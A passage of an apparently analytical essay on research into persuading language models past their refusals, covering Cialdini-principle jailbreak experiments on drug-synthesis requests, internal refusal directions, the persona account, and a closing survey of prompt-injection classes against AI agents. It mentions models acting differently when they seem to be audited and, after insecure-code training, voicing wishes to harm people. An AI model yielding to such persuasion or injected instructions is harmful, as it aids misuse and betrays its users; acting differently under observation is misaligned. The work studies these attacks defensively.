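In the group's published example of the main study's commitment pair, the control is again the bare question, and that control averaged 47%. If it was the bare question throughout, the persuasive prompts for authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and unity (45%) all did worse than the bare question. In the preliminary study, every persuasive prompt did better than the bare question.

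The reason seems to be the text around the principle. Most of these four prompts set up a short scene or a story about earlier contact, which apparently made the newer models more cautious. Adding the principle then restored some of the lost compliance. The opposite happened with scarcity and social proof. Their controls reached 54% and 57% compliance without any principle, perhaps because one was formatted like a message between computer programs and the other mentioned university courses.

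This weakens one conclusion that Meincke and colleagues draw, that a malicious user needs only well-known persuasion tactics. With their wordings, four of the seven tactics would have left that user worse off. This doesn't undermine the experiment as a test of the principles, because both versions of a pair have the same surroundings.

### Requests on the borderline

The researchers chose their six substances from what they call a calibrated band, where the models neither always refused nor always complied. The control rate of about 35% therefore partly reflects this selection and doesn't show how often these models help with drug requests in general.

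The selection of requests also affects the lift. If persuasion multiplied the odds of success by 1.9 for every request, one that succeeded 35% of the time without it would succeed about 51% of the time with it, but one that succeeded 1% of the time would only reach 1.9%. Developers worry most about requests that their models almost always refuse, and for those the increase could be too small to notice in ordinary testing.

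Meincke and colleagues used the band because a request that a model always refuses or always grants can't show whether persuasion makes a difference, as the GPT-4o pilot had demonstrated. They also report that persuasion raised compliance whether a substance's control rate was high or low. But every substance came from inside the band, so this doesn't settle what happens outside it. In the preliminary results, an appeal to authority raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from under 5% to over 95%, so firm refusals shouldn't be assumed to be safe.

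### What the commitment prompts add

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies and the weakest control. The control is a single question, while in the persuasive version the user first asks an easier question of the same kind, gets a full answer, and then asks the real one. The persuasive version is therefore much longer and includes an example of the kind of answer the user wants.

One could defend this by saying that foot-in-the-door needs a first request, so no control without one can match it. Freedman and Fraser handled a similar problem by including a group that only heard about the survey. The equivalent here would be to show the model the same easy question and answer as someone else's work, or to have it answer a different kind of question first.

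Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the second of these on nine models, including the three from the Wharton study. The final request was to say which organisation of a certain type deserves a particular criticism, which models often decline to do. In one condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question about organisations of that type, and compliance with the final request fell on all nine models.

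| Model | Opinion request alone | After a factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% |

Getting a model to agree to something first is evidently not enough. The results may differ because the earlier answer was the same kind of answer as the final one in the Wharton prompts but not in Jordan's. That would fit a tendency either to stay consistent or to follow examples. The two experiments also used very different final requests, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

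### Sisters and famous chemists

In the main study, the published authority and unity prompts have the model play a student who is asked the question by someone nearby. In the authority prompts, a famous chemist and a stranger are both present, and the two versions differ only in which of them asks. In the unity prompts, the person asking is either the student's sister or a woman the student has never seen before.

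These comparisons are tightly controlled, since only the asker changes, but the asker affects more than social pressure. A famous chemist has an obvious professional reason to ask a chemistry question, whereas a stranger asking a student how to make a drug is suspicious. The sister may have done better because she is family or because she seems less suspicious.

The pair with the sister also produced the most quoted result. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% for one substance. Across all models and substances, unity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, a much smaller but still large effect.

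Meincke and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why such cues work, and research on people has the same ambiguity. *Call Me A Jerk* supports the authority principle by citing a 1966 experiment in which nurses more often followed improper orders when a caller claimed to be a physician. The nurses could have been responding to a physician's greater power or to a physician's greater right to give medical orders. In the case of the sister, a third version with a stranger from the student's own college could help. If the stranger did as well as the sister, shared identity would be the better explanation, and if she did no better than any other stranger, trust would be.

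The main study also has the model play a student, and the sister is that character's. In the preliminary study, by contrast, the user told GPT-4o mini that the two of them were like family. The role can't explain the increase, because the control includes it too. Still, the result may have more to do with how the model predicts a student would treat his sister than with how it treats its user.

### One pair of prompts for each principle

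The 126,000 conversations use very few wordings. The researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle, then varied the substance and ran every combination 500 times. The repetition gives a precise estimate of what those prompts do, but hardly any information about what another appeal to authority or scarcity would do. Jordan similarly argues that precision depends more on how many different requests an experiment includes than on how often it repeats each one.

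The wording matters. Scarcity raised compliance with the insult request by 72 points in the preliminary study, but raised compliance in the main study by 9. Authority raised compliance with the first drug request by 91 points, but raised compliance in the main study by 10. Meincke and colleagues say the effects varied substantially with how they worded each principle, and they warn readers not to use the results as a ranking. Their web page for *Call Me A Jerk* adds that other approaches to the same principles gave varied results on other models. Social proof may also depend on which group the prompt cites. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a survey of people sways a model but a survey of AIs doesn't, although the preliminary prompts raised compliance by citing other language models.

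The warning about rankings should also cover the claim that all seven principles work, because the choice of wording affects that claim too. For the preliminary study, the researchers calibrated the prompts separately for each principle so that the rates wouldn't sit at 0% or 100%. For the newer models, they had to look for subtler versions, such as a deadline placed in a long list of dull technical details. Jordan describes the main study as preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. Preregistration prevents a team from choosing its analysis afterwards, but the team can still use prompts that did well in earlier trials.

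The main study is evidence that for each principle at least one wording raises compliance on these models, but not that an average appeal to authority or liking will. In their first paper, the researchers called their findings an "existence proof", and that description fits the second paper too. Developers still have reason to worry, since an attacker can also try several wordings and keep the best.

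### Models that recognised the tactic

The blunter wordings failed. During testing, the reasoning models sometimes named the tactic in the text they wrote before replying. One wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up." In some cases the model stated that time pressure would not work. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models that detect a tactic "rebel against it and do the opposite", and that compliance then drops sharply.

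This looks very much like persuasion knowledge, the ability Friestad and Wright described in shoppers, and the drop below the usual rate looks like reactance. Meincke and colleagues draw the same parallel and expect that models will get better at spotting persuasion and that persuaders will respond with subtler appeals, as happens among people.

This is an observation from testing, though, and the researchers gave Dolan no figures for it. Sorting the conversations by whether the model mentioned a tactic would not show that noticing the tactic causes refusal, because a model already likely to refuse may also be more likely to mention the flattery. A better experiment would present the same principle at several levels of bluntness, each with a matched control, and check whether compliance first rises and then falls below the control as bluntness increases.

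If crude appeals lower compliance and subtle ones raise it, the average effect of a persuasion principle depends on the mix of appeals tested, which complicates the main result. The main study used subtle appeals by design, at least for scarcity. Ordinary users who threaten, flatter or invent emergencies probably use crude appeals more often, which may make newer models more likely to refuse.

### The same principles on open models

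Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam published their tests of the same principles in October 2025, between the two Wharton studies. They had a language model without refusal training write the prompts and used hundreds of requests, compared with the Wharton group's handful, so their results depend much less on a single wording. But, like Zeng and colleagues, they had no matched controls.

They ranked the principles on each model by the average score their judge model gave the replies:

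| Model | Strongest | Second | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Scarcity | Social proof | Reciprocity |
| Llama 2 | Scarcity | Social proof | Reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | Scarcity | Social proof | Authority |
| Gemma 3 | Authority | Social proof | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unity | Authority | Reciprocity |
| Phi-4 | Authority | Unity | Reciprocity |

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam call these orders "persuasive fingerprints" and suggest that each model has its own. The differences could matter for defence, but the evidence that they are stable is weak. One model rewrote all the prompts, and it may simply write better appeals to scarcity than to reciprocity, which the researchers list as a limitation. Nobody has checked whether the fingerprints stay the same when a different model rewrites the prompts, as they should if they are stable.

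Their ranking of the principles also differs from the Wharton results. Commitment came fifth or sixth on all six models, whereas it was by far the strongest principle on the four Wharton models. This is probably because their prompts, like Zeng and colleagues', were single messages, which left no room for a real foot-in-the-door sequence. The two sets of experiments agree on almost nothing except that reciprocity was weak.

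As with the plain requests, the results depend on the measure. On Llama 3, persuasion more than doubled the keyword-based success rate, to 45.8%, but the judge model's average score reached only 0.079 out of 1.

For comparison, the researchers also tested logical appeal, a technique from Zeng and colleagues' list that consists of giving reasons and uses none of the seven principles. It succeeded more often than the seven principles put together on four of the six models. On Phi-4, it succeeded on 39.2% of requests, against 29.4% for the principles. The logical appeals were generated with existing jailbreak software, so part of their advantage may come from better writing. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that Cialdini's principles are especially powerful on models.

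### Tests by other researchers

No other team seems to have repeated the main Wharton experiment. Two lines of independent work bear on its conclusions.

*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports on simulated conversations in which models with a lower-status role were more likely to follow harmful requests. This supports the finding on authority by changing the status of the model instead of the person asking. According to PsyPost's *artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, the researchers gave six models, from a small Llama 3.1 to GPT-5, fourteen pairs of unequal roles. As with the student and the sister, the model was playing a role, so the effect may come from following that role.

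The other is Jordan's main experiment, on the door-in-the-face technique, in which the asker makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In Cialdini's original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who got only the smaller one. He attributed the difference to reciprocity: when the asker makes a concession, the other person feels obliged to make one too.

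Jordan wrote 60 requests for a critical opinion and a much more demanding version of each, which asked the model to rank every organisation of that type and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model got each smaller request ten times alone and ten times after the larger one. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it that way.

| Model | Smaller request alone | After the larger request |
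|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |

Three other Claude models also became more compliant, by 14 to 26 points. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. The technique therefore produced no reliable gain in compliance on any of the three models in the Wharton study, and it reduced compliance in one of them.

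Jordan also had the models refuse a large request on an unrelated subject before the smaller one. On all nine models, compliance was lower than after a related refusal, so something about retreating from a related request seems to raise compliance. On some models, however, having just refused lowers compliance more than the retreat raises it.

This experiment is also limited because its 60 requests all ask for an opinion, which is far from asking for drug synthesis. Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. On requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, no model's compliance rose significantly, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points.

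Still, Jordan's results are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the Wharton study. Meincke and colleagues describe susceptibility to persuasion as a general property of language models because it appeared in models from three companies. Jordan found that a well-established human technique can work on one model and backfire on another from the same company. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are among the smaller models their developers offer, and Haiku reacted to a retreat in the opposite way from the four larger Claude models. Only tests on those larger models can show whether the seven principles would raise their compliance.

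## What the results say about how models process requests

The controlled experiments show that changing who is asking, or what came earlier in the conversation, can change whether a model complies, but they don't show why. The Wharton group favours one explanation, and at least three others fit some of the same results.

To compare them with a harmless example, suppose a publisher's chatbot has the answer key to a maths workbook and instructions to keep it from pupils. The chatbot refuses most people who simply ask for the key, but sends it to a user who adds that she is a maths teacher.

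### Four explanations

Meincke and colleagues trace such responses to training. In the text that models learn from, people defer to experts, return favours, keep their commitments and go easier on members of their own group. A model that learns to predict this text picks up these patterns. Human raters then strengthen them by rewarding replies that seem polite and cooperative. On this parahuman account, the chatbot gives the teacher the key because people in the training text usually give teachers what they ask for.

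*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, explains jailbreaks without social psychology. Developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and a prompt can make the training to help outweigh the training to refuse. Refusal training also covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training does, so a model may be able to answer an unusually worded request that it hasn't learned to refuse. The teacher's sentence might work only because it makes her message look like the classroom questions that the chatbot normally answers.

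The chatbot could also treat a user's claim to be a teacher as evidence that her purpose is innocent, since teachers have a good reason to want an answer key. It would be estimating who is asking and why from a few clues, and anyone willing to lie could exploit that estimate.

The last explanation applies only to experiments. A model's training text includes descriptions of famous psychology studies and their results. When an experiment copies one of those studies, the model might recognise the set-up and produce the behaviour described in that text.

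| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned social responses | Cues that move people also move models, even if they say nothing about the user's purpose | Such cues have no effect |
| Competing or incomplete training | Many changes of wording work, including ones that would not move a person | Only socially meaningful changes work |
| Evidence about the user | A cue helps if honest users give it more often than dishonest ones, and hurts if they give it less often | A cue keeps working after the model learns that mostly dishonest users give it |
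| Playing a known part | Effects appear when the experiment is famous or the prompt names it | The same effects appear in unfamiliar tasks without a label |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Wei and his co-authors explain why refusal training leaves gaps, while the other explanations concern which cues exploit them. The preliminary Wharton study supports the first explanation, since compliance varied enormously even across its control prompts. But gaps alone don't predict that a prompt mentioning a sister will succeed more often than an otherwise identical one mentioning a stranger.

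### When a claim is good evidence

Some invented numbers show how the evidence explanation works. Suppose that 100 people ask for the answer key. Ninety of them have a good reason, and ten are pupils who want to copy. Of the 90, 30% state a profession, which makes 27 people. Only 5% of the pupils think of doing so, or half a pupil on average. Among the people who state a profession, the share with a good reason is

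27 / (27 + 0.5) ≈ 98%,

compared with 90% of everyone who asks. A chatbot that gives weight to the claim is behaving sensibly, even though it will occasionally send the key to a pupil.

Then word gets round, and 90% of the pupils start claiming to be teachers. The share becomes

27 / (27 + 9) = 75%.

The same sentence now lowers the chance that the user is honest. People who claim nothing are now the safer group, because 63 of the 64 who don't mention a profession have a good reason. The claim would carry no information if pupils made it as often as everyone else, 30% of the time.

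Whether the claim changes the outcome also depends on how likely a good reason must be before the chatbot grants a request. Before word spread, 63 of the people who claimed nothing had a good reason and an average of 9.5 did not, so the chance of a good reason behind a plain request was about 87%. For the teacher's request it was 98%. If the chatbot's threshold is 95%, it will refuse the plain request and grant the teacher's. It will refuse both if the threshold is 99% and grant both if it is 80%. Evidence of this strength matters only for requests near the borderline, and the Wharton group chose requests of that kind.

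A model presumably doesn't do this sum for each message. Training could still produce similar behaviour, because a model trained on many harmful requests with false credentials will tend to refuse when a new request contains them. This is a less dramatic explanation for the drop in compliance after a model detects a tactic, which Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro described to Dolan as rebellion. Honest users seldom need to invent a deadline or use heavy flattery. If a model treats obvious pressure as a sign of bad intent, compliance will fall without anything like reactance.

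A simple experiment could test whether a chatbot uses a user's claim to be a teacher as evidence or has a learned habit of deferring to teachers. The researcher would tell the chatbot that most users who recently claimed to be teachers turned out to be pupils. If the chatbot uses the claim as evidence, a request that includes it should now succeed less often than the plain request. If the chatbot defers out of habit, the warning would probably change the claim's effect much less.

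### Cues that say little about the user

Flattery, favours and deadlines reveal almost nothing about why someone wants an answer. In the reciprocity prompts that Meincke and colleagues published from their main study, the user gives the model notes that they photographed in the control version and copied out by hand in the persuasive one. The scarcity prompts differ only in whether a computer system is about to restart. Liking, reciprocity and scarcity raised compliance by 7 to 9 percentage points. These small increases are some of the best evidence that models have learned social responses, because the cues should have had no effect if models responded only to evidence about the user.

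The other four principles raised compliance by 10 to 36 points, and their prompts also supply more information: an asker with a professional reason, an asker the character can trust, a sign that the exercise is common, and a full answer to a similar question. We would expect this order if social habit and inference both contribute. But the pattern was found after the fact in seven pairs of prompts, and the gap between scarcity at 9 points and authority at 10 is too small to be meaningful.

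The evidence explanation does not easily account for the sister result. The sister and the stranger are both characters in a scene the user typed, so neither is evidence about the user. A model trying to work out what the user wants should treat the two versions alike, yet compliance nearly doubled when the sister asked. The evidence explanation could still hold if people who write about suspicious strangers seem more suspicious themselves, but it is simpler to suppose that the model continued the scene, in which a student is more likely to help his sister than a stranger.

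*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested social cues without harmful requests. Nine open models received personal dilemmas and doubtful statements, each in eight versions that kept the situation fixed and changed only the social cue or added an instruction to judge independently. One set consisted of forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models often sided with the user more when she asked for reassurance or described distress, although neither changes what she did. They tended to side with her less when instructed to judge independently.

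A user's distress suggests what kind of reply she hopes for, though it isn't evidence that she was right. A model that learned from human approval may give that reply. The result is therefore consistent with both learned social responses and a tendency to be helpful. It is only indirect evidence that either one explains jailbreaks, because refusal training doesn't normally teach a model to withhold sympathy.

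### Surveys of people and surveys of AIs

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that surveys of people sway models but surveys of AIs don't. This might seem to count against the parahuman account, because people tend to copy others like themselves, and an AI's obvious peers are other AIs.

A stronger response to surveys of people than to surveys of AIs doesn't favour either explanation, because both predict it. Human text often cites what most people think and, at least until recently, contained hardly any surveys of AIs. A model that learned from this text a habit of deferring to majority opinion would respond to surveys of people, even though it is an AI itself. A model that treats surveys as evidence would do the same, because what people find acceptable is relevant to whether a request is acceptable, while the approval of unnamed AIs is very weak evidence.

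It is also weak evidence, because the published remark comes with no figures and the group's own preliminary results point the other way.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, test a related question more systematically. They gave four models two-option questions in reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgment, after showing them answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed answers attributed to human experts significantly more than those attributed to other language models, even when the experts were wrong. In a second experiment, where one human and one language model disagreed, the models revised their answers more readily towards an expert.

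Following a mistaken expert can be rational, because a model that can't tell who is right does well to trust whoever is usually right. The experts differed from the AIs both in expertise and in being human. Researchers could isolate the effect of being human by stating that both groups had been right equally often in the past. The models were also answering questions rather than deciding whether to refuse requests, so the result is better evidence about whose information models use than about who can talk them out of a refusal.

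### Naming the experiment

In Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches another after several accomplices have given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants go along with the accomplices about a third of the time. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted this and other classic experiments for language models in a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. Five scripted participants wrote a wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replied. The prompt presented the task as either a routine group task or a replication of the Asch experiment. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols to make the task less like the textbook version.

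| Model | Lines, no label | Lines, Asch named | Symbols, no label | Symbols, Asch named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

The percentages show how often each model conformed to the wrong majority. Without the label, no model conformed to any meaningful extent. The label made almost no difference to the two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from never conforming to conforming five times out of six. In some of those replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway, so it hadn't simply misjudged the lines.

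The obvious explanation for gpt-oss-120B's behaviour is that it reproduces the role it learned from descriptions of the study. But the words "Asch conformity experiment" might act as an instruction to conform, even for a model that had no training data about the original study. Bose proposes mislabelling the task, for example with the name of a study on another bias, to see whether the behaviour depends on the label or the task, but he has not yet run that test.

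Naming an experiment doesn't always make a model reproduce its result, either. People often persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. Bose found practically no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The effect is as much a textbook staple as Asch's, so if the model reproduced every result it recognised, it should have reproduced this one too. However, Bose's prompts said outright that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have overridden any effect of naming the experiment.

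This explanation fits the Wharton results poorly. The published prompts don't name an experiment or principle, yet compliance still rose. When the models identified a tactic, they complied less, whereas gpt-oss-120B conformed more when it recognized the experiment. A weaker version is still possible, in which a model recognizes that a scene is artificial and treats the request as hypothetical. Bose cites earlier work in which reasoning models complied more with requests they took to be unreal and refused more when they seemed to be under audit. Matched controls largely address this possibility because the control scene is just as artificial as the persuasive one.

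In the unlabelled Asch trials, a unanimous majority had no effect on the models, yet social proof raised compliance by 19 points in the Wharton study. The two studies used different models, but another of Bose's experiments suggests that it may also matter whether a model knows the answer. The experiment measured anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. On its index, 0 means that the number has no effect and 1 means that the estimate moves all the way with it. People score about 0.49. The median score for gpt-oss-120B was exactly 0 for facts it knew, but its score was between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, which it could not know.

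Bose points out that using the anchor may be rational when the prompt contains no other information. A model can also determine for itself whether two lines match, while a borderline request has no obvious right answer. If the comparison holds, social cues would matter most when a model has little else to base its answer on. The anchoring result makes this idea plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it comes from one model and doesn't involve refusals.

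### Harm and refusal inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a persuasive prompt makes a request seem harmless or merely weakens the refusal. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the difference in its internal states. As a model processes a prompt, each token has a long list of numbers associated with it, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

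direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in the space of a model's possible internal states that affects refusal. Removing this direction from the model's states largely disabled its refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A persuasive prompt could therefore succeed by reducing the state's component along that direction.

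Later work shows that describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of harmful requests, impossible tasks and questions with missing information. Many of the directions differed substantially, yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect: it refused more of everything, including harmless requests. An experimenter can therefore control refusal with any one of these directions, even though the model represents different kinds of refusal differently. This doesn't show how an ordinary prompt changes whether a model refuses, and the study did not test persuasion prompts separately.

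The difference between the two averages could reflect harm, refusal or both, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They examined the model's internal state at the end of the user's message and again after the fixed markers that introduce the reply. These requests mostly grouped with others of similar harmfulness at the end of the message, but after the markers they grouped with others that the model treated the same way.

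To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question that the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing a harmless request's states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

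The experiments included persuasion prompts made with the method of Zeng and colleagues. In some cases, the model internally classified a successful persuasion prompt as harmless. Other jailbreaks mostly weakened refusal, sometimes while the model still internally classified the request as harmful. The table shows how often the model still internally classified a request as harmful after accepting it.

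| Model | Computer-searched strings | Jailbreak templates | Persuasive rewrites | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

Persuasion seems to work in both ways. On Llama 2, the reading was harmless for more than half of the successful persuasion prompts. But on every model, a large share succeeded even though the reading was still harmful. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the reading was harmful more often for persuasion prompts than for the plain harmful requests that the models had accepted. The case that persuasion has a special effect on the reading of harm therefore depends heavily on Llama 2, the oldest of the three. The comparison with plain requests is rough because they came from a different dataset.

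Persuasive rewrites also replace the wording of the original request, whereas the other attacks keep it and add a computer-searched string or a template, a difference unrelated to social influence. Some of the rewrites that Zeng and colleagues published asked for less than the original. Zhao and colleagues had no matched controls, so they could not tell whether a lower reading of harm came from milder wording, an added research pretext, a smaller request or the persuasion technique.

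The comparison with Llama Guard 3 suggests that persuasion prompts work by disguising harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, flagged none of the persuasion prompts that had worked on Llama 2, 6.8% of those that had worked on Llama 3 and 17.8% of those that had worked on Qwen2. It doesn't answer the user, so a tendency to be helpful can hardly explain its mistakes. The rewritten requests probably looked less dangerous. But Llama Guard 3 is also a language model, so an appeal to authority might affect its labels as well as another model's answers.

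A model's internal representation of harm seems to last longer when the request keeps its wording. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put harmful requests and harmless ones of the same form into identical role-play settings and measured how much of the normal internal difference between them remained. For harmful requests that three models no longer refused under role-play, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained where the reply began. For requests the models still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained where the reply began.

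Under role-play, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction has much less influence on the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by editing the states just before the reply, which shows that those states affect the outcome. Related edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests, by an extra 87.4 percentage points in one case, so they did not selectively restore refusals of harmful requests. The averages for two of the three models are harder to interpret because the plain prompts included a short standard instruction that the role-play prompts lacked. The third model had no such difference and showed the same pattern.

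Some of their settings, such as academic analysis, resemble a research pretext, but the study doesn't isolate any of Cialdini's principles. The Wharton group tested closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't examine, so the obvious next experiment is to run pairs like the sister and the stranger on open models and record the states at both points. Most of the models in the internal studies are far smaller than the Wharton group's, at 7 to 14 billion weights.

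Even that experiment could miss part of the answer, because the harmfulness direction concerns the request rather than the user's purpose, which the evidence explanation depends on. A chatbot may represent an answer key as equally risky whoever asks for it and still infer that a particular user is probably a teacher. Researchers would need to find a separate internal measure of purpose and check whether changing it changes compliance.

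### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, offers a broader account that makes the parahuman one more specific. According to the paper, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this view, users mainly interact with that character, so its traits predict much of what the system will do.

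Part of their evidence comes from unexpected effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming questions have later expressed a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if the training implied that the Assistant is the sort of character who sabotages others than if it only taught a lesson about code. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it then implied nothing bad about the character. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found an internal direction associated with the Assistant. This direction exists even before a model is trained to act as the Assistant, and at that stage it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

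If the account is right, social cues could affect refusal in two ways. The Assistant might stay in character and respond as a helpful professional would, for instance by trusting a teacher. Or the prompt might bring out a different character. Marks and colleagues mention research in which emotional conversations moved a model's states away from the Assistant's usual region and made it behave less like the Assistant. An emotional appeal might therefore work by weakening the character that normally refuses, rather than by persuading it.

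Bose found that a one-sentence description of a character made gpt-oss-120B much less likely to refuse to divide points between two arbitrary groups, a classic test of favouritism. When the prompt named the study and used the textbook groups, the model refused 23.8% of the time. Refusals fell to 2.5% after a description of an agreeable character and to 1.9% after a disagreeable one. Since opposite personalities had almost the same effect, agreeableness can't explain the drop. Bose leaves open whether any assigned identity would have a similar effect.

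In another experiment, a scripted peer asked the model for something burdensome, in some cases after doing it a favour. When given an agreeable character description, the model always complied, and when given a disagreeable one, it almost never did, whether or not the peer had done it a favour. Without a character description, the effect of the favour had no consistent direction. The results give little support to a general habit of reciprocity, although Bose excluded the experiment from his main results because the character descriptions overwhelmed the effect he was trying to measure.

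The persona account is hard to test using a model's failures. Marks and colleagues explain the success of strings found by computer search as a fault in the simulation, comparable to a story going wrong because its author is drunk. That may be correct, but if any unlikely response can be explained as such a fault, few responses could be evidence against the theory. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a system's behaviour the account explains. Their evidence includes no test of persuasion, so applying the account to jailbreaks extends their argument.

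### What "persuaded" can mean

Persuasion usually means changing someone's mind, but people can comply without changing their minds. Many of Milgram's "teachers" sweated and trembled as they continued, which suggests that the experimenter got them to act without convincing them that the shocks were right. A model that answers a request while still internally representing it as harmful shows a similar separation between judgment and action, though those measurements don't imply that the model feels any conflict.

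Some researchers define a model's belief as the answer it gives. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) counts a model's reply to a yes-or-no question as its stated belief, and a reversal after persuasive messages as a change of belief. Such reversals are easy to measure, but they don't show whether the model now treats the claim as true in other contexts or has only changed its reply.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured stated beliefs and behaviour separately. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases, depending on the persuasion technique. Its behaviour also shifted, but the choice of technique made little difference, apart from a small increase with cues from elites. A technique that is especially effective at changing a model's stated beliefs may therefore be no more effective than others at changing its behaviour.

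Persuasion still worked with reasoning switched on, but this doesn't show that susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, as Meincke and colleagues infer. A model might openly reason that a teacher probably has a good purpose, and comply for that reason. Their inference would need evidence that cues change compliance even when the written reasoning gives them no weight. Even that evidence would need support from internal measurements, because written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused an answer.

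"Persuaded" can have a stricter meaning that doesn't assume a model has conscious beliefs. Suppose a user says she is a teacher, and the chatbot gives her the answer key, offers a marking scheme, explains common mistakes that pupils make and stops addressing her as a pupil. When she admits that she lied, it withdraws the key. Her claim would be guiding many responses in the way a belief does, and one could say that the chatbot had accepted it. If the claim affects only whether the key appears, and a small change of wording removes the effect, then it has changed the output without persuading the chatbot, although both cases count equally towards a compliance rate.

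## False identities and social pressure against AI agents, 2024 to 2026

The chatbot with the answer key can only produce text, but an AI agent can also act. It is a language model connected to software that lets it, for instance, send email, change files or pay a bill. It often works through many steps without asking its user about each one. An impostor who deceives an agent can therefore get money, documents or control of an account, much as he could by deceiving an employee.

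In some ways an AI agent is an easier target than a person. A clerk who gets a call from someone claiming to work in IT can hang up and ring the number in the company directory, but many agents can check a claim only against the messages they have received. The owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page also reach the model as text in the same input, and the model has to work out which parts to obey.

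Security researchers call an attack prompt injection when the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the user or the application. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of such attacks, distinguishes it from a jailbreak, which targets the model's own safety training. Most of the attacks described below are not jailbreaks in that sense. Developers don't train models to refuse ordinary office work such as forwarding a list of yesterday's emails. Forwarding the list does harm only when the person asking has no right to the emails, so the agent has to judge that person's permission as well as the content of the request.

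### Authority claimed and authority forged

Damianakis and Psounis sort prompt injections into six classes by what the attacker changes while the request stays the same. They call the scheme PIAtlas. In the examples below, an outsider wants a hotel's email assistant to send him next week's breakfast menu. The last two columns show how many of the labelled attacks contain each class. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attacks from published benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant.

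| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Orders the assistant to drop its other work | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Makes the message look like a notice from the assistant's own software | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Writes in Morse code | 5% | 69% |
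| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Writes that he is the head chef | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Asks the assistant to play a waiter who reads out menus | 14% | 4% |
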